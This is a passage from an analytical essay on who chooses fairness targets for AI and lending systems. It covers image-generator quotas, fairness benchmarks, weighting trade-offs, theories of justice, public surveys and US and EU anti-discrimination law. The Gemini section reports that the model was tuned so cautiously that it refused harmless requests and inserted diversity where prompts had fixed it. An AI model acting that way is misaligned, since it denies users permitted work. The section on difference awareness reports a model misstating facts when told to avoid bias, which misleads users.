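Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, leave the choice of target to the user and focus on how to enforce it. Their tool works with image generators that the user cannot retrain. The user might ask for equal shares, the published statistics for an occupation, or some other mix. A language model looks up any statistics it needs, with sources and a confidence rating, and rewrites the request into one version for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian". If a group's target share is q and the user wants N images, the tool makes about qN from that group's version. It records the target and the sources so that others can check them.

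To audit the result, Nizam and Davis measure skin tone in the images and calculate

alignment error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the observed share of skin tone i and qᵢ is its target share. Suppose the target is one third each of light, medium and dark skin, and a set of 60 images contains 30, 18 and 12. The error is

(0.50 − 0.33)² + (0.30 − 0.33)² + (0.20 − 0.33)² = 0.047

If the user had declared a target of 50%, 30% and 20%, the same images would have an error of zero.

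Nizam and Davis tested the tool on 30 occupations. For high-status jobs such as doctor and judge, 69% of the main model's original images showed the second-lightest of six skin types, and fewer than 2% showed the two darkest. With a target of equal shares, these figures became 27% and 30%. The average error across all the occupations fell from 0.129 to 0.030, and fell for three other image models too.

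Two earlier methods, EntiGen and ITI-GEN, made the imbalance worse, with average errors of 0.378 and 0.335, because most of their images showed people with dark skin. Nizam and Davis think this happens because captions in the training data often mention dark skin but rarely mention light skin, so the model reacts much more strongly to descriptions of dark skin. A third method, Fair Diffusion, had a lower error than the quotas on medium-status jobs (0.009 against 0.027), but its error on low-status jobs was 0.170, about twice as high as with no correction.

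For occupations, the tool sets its quotas by race but measures the results by skin tone, which doesn't correspond exactly to race. Its equal target gives the same share to each racial group the language model lists, so it depends on the categories in the way Zheng and colleagues describe. An audit shows only whether the images match the target, not whether the target is a good one. In a stress test, a target of 80% Black people produced images in which 86% of the people had the darkest skin type. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that people could misuse the tool to leave a group out altogether.

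### The Gemini controversy

In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini app. Users soon found that it drew Black Vikings, Asian Nazis and female popes without anyone asking for them. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, Gemini often downplayed or ignored white people. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) that some of the images were "inaccurate or even offensive".

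According to Raghavan, quoted in BusinessWorld, Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Raghavan also said the model had become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

A range of people is a defensible target for a request such as "a doctor". Gemini's mistake was to apply that target even when the request had already determined attributes such as gender. A picture of a medieval pope as a woman is wrong because medieval popes were men, whereas an invented chief executive can be a man or a woman. The principle that no single output is an error therefore holds only for attributes that the request leaves open.

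*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch et al., 2025) tests whether image models vary gender and race when a prompt leaves them open but not when it implies them. Of its 60 prompts, 20 leave both open, such as "farmer", 20 imply a gender, such as "pope", and 20 imply a race, such as "Maasai person". Precision is the share of the gender and race categories in a model's images that fit the prompt, and recall is the share of the expected categories that appear. Most models had high precision but low recall, which means they rarely showed people who didn't fit the prompt but showed too narrow a range of people when gender or race was open. Adobe's Firefly had the highest recall of the unmodified models, but it more often made Gemini's mistake of showing people who didn't fit the prompt.

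Steering images towards "male" or "female" at random increased variety but also made some popes female. A better method had a language model decide which attributes a prompt left open and rewrite the prompt accordingly. Applied to Stable Diffusion 3.5, this method gave higher precision and recall than either the unmodified model or Firefly. Much of the apparent conflict between diversity and accuracy therefore came from ignoring what the user had asked for.

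Someone still has to decide which facts a generated image must match. Friedrich and colleagues treat "president of the United States" as male because no woman has held the office. That restriction is right for a portrait of a past president, but a film-maker imagining the 2060 election may not want it.

### Matching facts and equalising groups

Other requests really do force a choice. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-or-Fair*, prove that there is a limit to how evenly a model can spread its answers across groups at a given level of factual accuracy. Suppose a question asks which of k groups has the highest rate of something, and a share a of the model's answers are correct. The answers are most even when the wrong ones are split equally among the other groups. On a scale where 1 means equal shares, the evenness can be at most

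−a logₖ a − (1 − a) logₖ [(1 − a)/(k − 1)]

With two groups, a model that is right half the time can be perfectly even. At 90% accuracy, its evenness can be at most 0.47, and at 100% accuracy it must be zero.

For a factual question this is hardly a dilemma, because nobody should want half the answers to be wrong. Huang and colleagues likewise want accuracy on questions about 19 US statistics, such as income and life expectancy, and even answers on questions about individuals, such as which of four people is likeliest to be a shoplifter. A model can do well on both tests because they measure different things. GPT-4o correctly answered 96% of the factual questions about sex and 55% of those about race. It scored above 96 out of 100 for fairness on the questions about individuals, for both sex and race.

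The rule for individuals is also a choice of target. When the researchers first told GPT-4o which sex had the higher rate, it picked someone of that sex 66% of the time. They wanted 50% and count the difference as a bias. But if a model has only a person's sex, race and age, a calibrated prediction would follow the group rates. The 50% target is better justified as a refusal to accuse people on so little evidence than as a way to make guesses more accurate.

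Their fairness score also gives a perfect score to any model whose answers have the same distribution for opposite questions, such as who is most and least likely to shoplift, so a model that always drew men would score perfectly. That makes sense if fairness means not linking a group to good or bad traits, but the model would score badly if the target were equal shares or the makeup of the resident population.

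### When to treat groups differently

Language models are also asked questions on which the groups differ. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about whether a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search by religion. Under US law it may prefer Jewish candidates, so a model that treats all religions alike gets the answer wrong.

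Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring group differences. They also distinguish descriptive questions, which have factual answers, from normative ones, which depend on values. More than half of the earlier benchmarks don't specify which kind of question they use, so they lack a clear target. For example, one prompt has a model complete "The woman worked as" without specifying whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it ought to be.

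Their own benchmark has 16,000 questions. In half of them the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. One score, difference awareness, is the share of the first half that a model answers correctly. The other, contextual awareness, is

correct distinctions/(correct distinctions + distinctions where there should be none)

A model that got every real difference right but also named a group in all the other questions would score 100% on the first and 50% on the second.

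In late 2024, two models that scored almost perfectly on popular fairness tests rarely scored above 75% on either measure. Telling models to avoid bias usually lowered their difference awareness. One model had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but when told to avoid bias, it said that neither sex was.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspect that models can often recognise such differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They had ten models first decide whether a relevant difference existed, then answer. This gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test, even against a method that showed the model a pair of worked examples from the same test. But correcting the model's first decision did not always improve its final answer, so confusing the two steps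 can't be the whole problem.

Zhang and colleagues used only normative questions, on which a higher score means closer agreement with a target that somebody chose. Some of the "correct" answers are controversial. One question asks whether there should be an effort to raise the number of Black or white Americans who teach in colleges. The "correct" answer is "Black Americans", because they are underrepresented. A model might choose "no effort is needed" because it missed this fact or because it reflects the view that hiring should ignore race. Wang and colleagues accept that users may reject some of these values and advise them to pick the tests that suit their purpose.

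### What carries over from classifiers

Zheng and colleagues examine 13 standard fairness criteria and find that none can be used to decide which groups a generative model should depict. Equal error rates, calibration and predictive parity all compare a prediction with what happened to a real person, but a borrower invented by a model never repays or defaults. The theorems about conflicts between these criteria therefore don't apply. Demographic parity comes closest because it doesn't involve an outcome, but it compares decisions about people whose groups are already known, whereas a generative model produces the group as part of its output.

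The two targets still conflict in a simpler way, because the share of women among the chief executives a model depicts cannot be both 33.0% and 49.8%. For any share between them, the distances to the two targets add up to 16.8 percentage points, so moving closer to one means moving equally far from the other. This sum is like the fixed total in Elzayn and Goldin's accounting identity, except that a more accurate model would not reduce this sum.

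Shares also have to add up to 100%, so an image generator can't increase one group's share without reducing another's. The lender, by contrast, could approve more people in group B without refusing anyone in A. The generator can still level down by depicting nobody, as Gemini did during the pause.

The Pareto frontier also applies to generative models. Bochernitsan and colleagues compared how evenly image models depict groups with how well the images match the request, and found that most default settings were not on the frontier. Designers could therefore improve one measure without worsening the other, much as the lender with a careless loan officer could.

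This assumes that the model is inventing people. If the lender instead pasted its 2,000 applications into a chatbot and asked who would repay, the applicants would again belong to groups and have outcomes, so the impossibility theorems would apply to the chatbot's answers however the lender worded the request.

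## Who chooses the target and how

Amsterdam's officials decided which wrongful flags to equalise, and Google's staff decided how much variety Gemini should show. Both groups made a moral choice for many people who had no say in it. The lender, which also has to choose, can decide how much fairness matters before or after looking at the options, follow a theory of justice, or ask the people affected. These methods can lead to different decisions about the same applicants.

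### What a weight commits the lender to

A designer can give fairness a weight before searching for a rule. Valdrighi and colleagues, for example, use a weight between 0 and 1. At 0 the search considers only the decision-maker's losses, and at 1 it considers only fairness. If w is the weight, the lender could maximise

(1 − w) × profit − w × gap in approval rates

with the gap in percentage points. The cheapest way to narrow the gap by one point is to refuse another 10 people in A who score 0.5, which costs 5. That is worthwhile if w is greater than 5(1 − w), which means above about 0.83. With a lower weight the lender keeps its original rule, and with a higher one it closes the whole gap.

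A weight of 0.5 leaves the gap exactly as it was, even though it sounds like equal concern for profit and fairness. If the lender counted its profit in hundreds, the turning point would fall to about 0.05, and the same weight would close the gap completely. Nobody can choose a weight sensibly without knowing the units, because the weight sets how much profit the lender will give up to narrow the gap by one point. At w = 0.9, the lender will give up as much as 9, because 0.9/0.1 = 9.

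The result also depends on what the weight applies to. The table compares weighting the gap with weighting the lower of the two approval rates, which is the maximin target.

| Weight on fairness | Fairness means a smaller gap | Fairness means raising the lower approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | No change (profit 1,600) | No change (profit 1,600) |
| 0.85 | Refuse 200 more in A (1,500) | No change (1,600) |
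| 0.93 | Refuse 200 more in A (1,500) | Approve 200 more in B (1,400) |
| 0.97 | Refuse 200 more in A (1,500) | Approve everyone (1,000) |

In the middle column, nobody in B gets an extra loan at any weight below 1, because refusing people in A is always cheaper than lending to more people in B. A manager who raised the weight from 0.85 to 0.97 out of concern for B would change nothing.

Some compromises cannot be reached with any weight. Each point of the gap costs the same 5, so if closing one point is worthwhile, closing all 20 is too. A lender that wanted a gap of 10 points would have to set 10 as a limit instead. *Pareto Efficient Fairness in Supervised Learning* (2021) shows that reweighting produces the desired compromise when the frontier is smooth and convex, but adds that most problems do not meet these conditions. A single weight also leaves other criteria unprotected, a problem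 that Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) see in many fairness tools.

### Choosing after seeing the options

The alternative is to compute many rules on the frontier first and then let someone pick one. In *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, Champion (2025) separates the question of when to choose from the more technical question of whether priorities steer the search. Champion calls a search "biased", without implying criticism, if it aims at one compromise, and "unbiased" if it maps many without favouring any.

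Champion argues that both kinds of search reliably find rules on the frontier. In a test on US incomes, the unbiased search found better compromises in some regions when the goal was to reduce disparities by sex, and the biased search did so when the goal was to reduce disparities by race. The choice between them therefore has to depend on other values. A biased search needs fewer resources to produce a single model. An unbiased search usually gives finer control over the compromise and adapts more easily to new data, which matters if the population keeps changing.

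Champion suggests that people with clear requirements can state them in advance, while people without them learn from seeing the options. The lending table supports this, since "Refuse 200 more people in A" is much easier to judge than "0.85". But a manager who sees the profit from every rule before choosing may pick the most profitable one and then look for a definition of fairness that fits it.

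Champion mentions looking for a "knee" when nobody has clear preferences. This is a point on the frontier after which a small gain on one objective requires a large loss on another. Under maximin, each extra percentage point in B's approval rate costs the lender 10 until B reaches 80%. After that it costs 20, because the lender must also approve more people in A to raise the lower rate. The knee is therefore at 80% for both groups. It is a convenient place to stop, but it is there only because A's approval rate was already 80%, which is not a moral reason to choose it.

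Designers can also automate the choice. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) picks the point on the frontier closest to an ideal in which every objective has its best value, in the expectation that this method will not favour any objective. But whoever chooses the scale for each objective still determines which point is closest. For the lender, the ideal is a profit of 1,600 with no gap. If the lender measures profit in single units and the gap in points, the closest point has a gap of about 19 points. If it measures profit in hundreds, the closest point has almost no gap. If it measures each loss as a share of the largest possible loss on the frontier, the gap is 10 points.

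### Following a theory of justice

Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, objects that computing a frontier gives no reason to prefer one point on it. He looks for that reason in John Rawls's principles, which he turns into a procedure.

In Buijsman's procedure, the designer first asks whether the decision controls access to positions in society, as hiring and education do. If so, Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity applies, and Buijsman recommends demographic parity, sometimes only among people with similar qualifications. For other decisions he uses Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities that benefit the worst-off. The designer then focuses on the type of error that most affects people's welfare, and gives up accuracy only if this makes the worst-off group better off in absolute terms. For cancer diagnosis, that probably means equalising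 false negative rates, because a missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm that doctors can check. For loans, it suggests focusing on false positives, because defaults do so much damage.

Buijsman applies this to a study of mortgage applications in which fairness methods raised the number of approved black applicants by 165% but raised the overall false positive rate by 362%. The narrower gap does not justify the change unless the extra loans did black applicants more good than the extra defaults did harm, and Buijsman suspects they did not.

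Under this procedure, the lender considers how loans affect borrowers' lives instead of choosing among criteria. Four out of five people who score 0.2 default, so lending to them helps on average only if a repaid loan does more than four times as much good as a default does harm. If it does, the lender should approve more of them in B, as far as it can without going bankrupt. Otherwise it should not, whatever the gap. The instruction is clear, but Buijsman admits that designers will often lack the information to follow it.

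The target also depends on earlier choices. Buijsman treats health care mainly under the difference principle but accepts that someone could treat it under equal opportunity, which would change the target. A small-business loan is equally hard to classify. Someone must also identify the worst-off, who may be the poorest applicants in both groups rather than everyone in B. A libertarian would not start from Rawls. Buijsman rejects a rival method that scores each model under several moral theories and weights the scores by how likely each theory is to be true, partly because those weights are harder to choose than a fairness measure for one use. That objection is fair, but adopting a single theory is also a choice of weights, because it gives that theory all the weight.

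### When nobody can rank the options

The methods so far assume that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Sahlgren and Laitinen, in *Computing Apples and Oranges?*, question this assumption using the example of a technology company hiring an ethicist. Alex is a well-published philosopher, and Connie is a computer scientist with industry experience. Neither seems better. If they were equal, one more publication would make Alex the better candidate, but it doesn't seem to. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that we can compare them, but neither is better and they are not equal.

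Not everyone accepts this fourth relation. Some philosophers think that either one candidate is better or the two are exactly equal, but we can't tell which. Others think some values come in broad bands, like school grades, so Alex and Connie are equal because they fall in the same band.

Sahlgren and Laitinen apply these ideas to choices between fairness criteria, but the same difficulty can arise between fairness and accuracy, or fairness and profit. Suppose a committee cannot rank the lender's original rule, which earns 1,600, against demographic parity, which earns 1,500. A saving then raises the lender's profit under parity to 1,510. If the committee still can't rank the two, no exact weight on fairness relative to profit describes its view, because any weight that made the original options equal would now favour parity.

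The committee can still choose rationally. It can reject any rule that is worse in every respect, such as the one used by the careless loan officer. Chang thinks people can create a reason to choose one of the remaining options by committing themselves to it. Others would leave the choice to a fair procedure, such as a vote. Sahlgren and Laitinen accept that both approaches may be useful, but object to treating every trade-off this way, because justice may give us a reason to prefer one option, such as the one that most helps the worst-off. They think people should test fairness criteria against each other, like job applicants, and replace them if better ones turn up.

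Commitment also protects the committee from making a series of defensible changes that leaves it worse off. Suppose it switches from the original rule to parity, then switches back a year later, and ends up with its old approval rates but a profit of 1,550, which is 50 less than it started with. It could defend each switch because it couldn't rank the two options. A committee that changes its mind therefore needs a better reason than that both options were permissible.

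*Fairness without Regret* (2019) finds an advantage in this kind of uncertainty. In one example, a college ranks applicants by a mixture of IQ and grades, and no exact mixture is better justified than another. The college admits two men if it uses equal weights, but a man and a woman if it uses a weight of 0.35. If both weights are reasonable, it can choose the second for its fairness without giving up anything it had good reason to want. The lender could choose between equally good definitions of default in the same way. This works only if the definitions are equally good, and an organisation that wants a particular result will be tempted to say that they are.

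### Asking people

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tested which criterion best matches ordinary people's judgements. They recruited 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for paid tasks, and assigned 100 to a scenario about predicting crime and 100 to a scenario about skin cancer. Each question showed ten imaginary people with their race, sex and actual outcome, along with the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants said which algorithm was more discriminatory. After each answer, a program chose the next question to distinguish between four candidate criteria in as few questions as possible, so nobody had to answer more than 20.

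Demographic parity best fitted the answers of 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. The researchers had expected equal error rates to fit best for crime and equal accuracy for cancer, but almost nobody's answers fitted any criterion other than demographic parity. The answers of 14% of participants in the crime scenario and 24% in the cancer scenario did not clearly fit any criterion.

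This is weaker support for demographic parity than it looks. Participants saw ten faces on a screen, which makes unequal predictions easier to notice than unequal error rates, which have to be counted. To test whether this affected the results, the researchers ran a separate study that displayed the disparities, with 20 people for each scenario. Demographic parity still fitted 17 of the 20 for crime, but only 9 for cancer. The main experiment also couldn't measure how much accuracy people would give up for equality, because the algorithms in each pair were equally accurate. When separate questions made people choose between the two, they put more weight on accuracy if lives were at stake. The participants also had no personal stake in the outcome, and 74% were liberal, compared with 33% of Americans.

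In the seven years since that experiment, surveys such as the one about rides to court have asked more directly about trade-offs, and a larger study has included people affected by such decisions. That study, the Max Planck Institute's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), surveyed more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain about the use of AI to decide welfare claims. Participants chose between waiting longer for a human administrator, for example eight weeks, and using a faster AI system that was 5 to 30% more likely to reject a valid claim. About a fifth of the American sample received benefits, and the British survey recruited equal numbers of people with and without Universal Credit, a benefit for low-income households.

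Benefit recipients were much less willing to accept the AI system. People who didn't receive benefits overestimated how far recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Telling participants that they could appeal to a human made little difference. The researchers did not ask which fairness criterion a welfare office should use, but their results show why the average answer can mislead. Suppose 60% of non-recipients and 30% of recipients would accept a system. In a sample where one person in five receives benefits, 54% would accept it, although most of the recipients, whose cases it is used to decide, would not.

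### What American law rules out

Whoever chooses the target must follow the law, which in the United States restricts the means of reaching a target more than the target itself. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment (treating someone differently because of a characteristic such as race) from disparate impact (applying a neutral policy that burdens one group more than others without a legitimate justification).

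The ban on disparate treatment makes separate cut-offs risky. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds including race, religion, sex and national origin in any aspect of a credit transaction. If A and B were racial groups, a lender that used cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.3 would refuse some people it would have approved if they had belonged to the other group. In 1991, Congress amended Title VII of the Civil Rights Act to forbid different cut-off scores on job tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Many rules on the Pareto frontier are therefore illegal or at least hard to defend.

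Under disparate-impact law, a large gap in approval rates between groups can start a case, but a lender with a good business reason for the gap may win it. So the law makes the lender explain a departure from demographic parity but does not require parity itself.

The federal government is now withdrawing from this area. An executive order of April 2025 set a policy to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules for consumer lending, published *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Under this rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026, the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The rule ended a standard that NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* dates to 1977. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing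 disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

These changes do not repeal the statutes. As the CFPB acknowledges, the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under Title VII since 1971 and under the Fair Housing Act since 2015, but has never ruled on whether the credit act allows them. A mortgage applicant in B could therefore still bring such a claim under the Fair Housing Act, but the new rule would stop someone refused a car loan from bringing one under the credit act.

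The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which had let lenders design loans for groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* explains that the rule prohibits or limits programmes that select customers by characteristics such as race, sex or religion. This removes one of the few lawful ways the lender could have deliberately treated B differently.

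The courts may still reverse these changes. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers sued to overturn the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that it was the second such suit.

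### States and model outputs

Some states are moving the other way. New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025 that covers home lending and employment. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that the lenders' trade group sued in September 2026, arguing that the safest way to comply is to consider race, which federal law forbids. No court had ruled on this when Romero wrote.

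The tension the lenders have identified is real, but a lender can sometimes avoid both an illegal gap and an illegal cut-off. For example, it could count people who pay late but in full as good borrowers and retrain its model. Applying that rule to both groups might narrow the gap. If no neutral change narrows it enough, the lender has to rely on its business justification.

Colorado has retreated from the most ambitious state law. Its 2024 act was meant to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination by placing duties on developers (PYMNTS, *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation*, 2026). The state repealed and replaced the act on 14 May 2026, before it took effect (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC* (2026), calls the new act narrower and notes that it and California's regulations on automated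 decisions both start on 1 January 2027.

Colorado's detailed rules were still in draft in late October. The draft includes a duty of meaningful human review, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a letter in which the US Chamber of Commerce asks for more time to comply. Human review may help an applicant whom the model has misjudged, but it doesn't establish whether the reviewer should aim for equal approval rates, equal error rates or neither.

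An executive order of July 2025 directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. This settles how a model the government buys should describe a medieval pope, but it gives much less guidance on how often an invented chief executive should be a woman, because people who favor 33% and people who favor 50% can each call their own figure neutral.

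### European law

European Union law also distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits a neutral practice that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. As in American disparate-impact law, the lender may keep a gap it can justify.

A lender can't check for racial bias without knowing applicants' race, and EU data protection law restricts the collection of such data. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems, which include most credit-scoring systems, to process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.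 This lets a lender measure gaps between groups, but the article does not specify which gap counts as bias or authorise separate cut-offs.

National law can be more specific about how to favour a disadvantaged group. Finland lets an employer choose a candidate from an underrepresented group among applicants with "roughly the same qualifications". Sahlgren and Laitinen argue that separate cut-offs do not fit this description because they hold the groups to different standards from the start. The employer would have to assess everyone the same way first and could then use group membership only to choose between applicants with similar results, not to guarantee a group a set approval rate.

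### Experts, firms or the public

Within these limits, the law leaves most of the choice to whoever runs the system, usually a firm advised by experts. There is a good case for this, because fairness constraints have effects few people would predict, such as loans that lower the average credit score of the group they were meant to help. Nobody told the Mechanical Turk participants that a lender could equalise approval rates by refusing more people. A firm also bears the consequences of its mistakes, and it can revise a target faster than a legislature can when the population changes.

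Statisticians can calculate what a rule will do, for example that parity with 1,400 loans takes 100 loans from A and gives 100 to B, but they have no special authority to say whether the gains justify the losses. Firms also have an interest in the answer. Cofone asks "whose version of accuracy governs the system" and argues that talk of a trade-off between fairness and accuracy can shield companies that mainly want to cut costs, by presenting their choice of objective as a technical necessity.

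If the public chooses the target, a majority can outvote the people the system judges, and the welfare surveys suggest that it will also misunderstand them. Consultation may not change the decision either. Amsterdam went ahead after its Participation Council asked it to stop, and the CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its lending rule and then adopted the rule as proposed.

It makes more sense to divide the work between experts and a body that includes people subject to the decisions. The experts can calculate the options and describe how each would affect people, including how many would lose a loan and how many would default. The body can then choose among the options and set limits on the harm that any group may suffer. The case for this division is strongest when a public authority decides about people who cannot go elsewhere, as with welfare. It is weaker for a private lender with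 many competitors, where publishing the target and its effects may be enough.

Even then, the people affected will disagree. An applicant in group A who scored 0.5 and one in group B who scored 0.2 may each want the loan that the other would get. If the people affected vote on the lender's rule, the larger group will probably win, so someone has to decide beforehand how much say each group should have.
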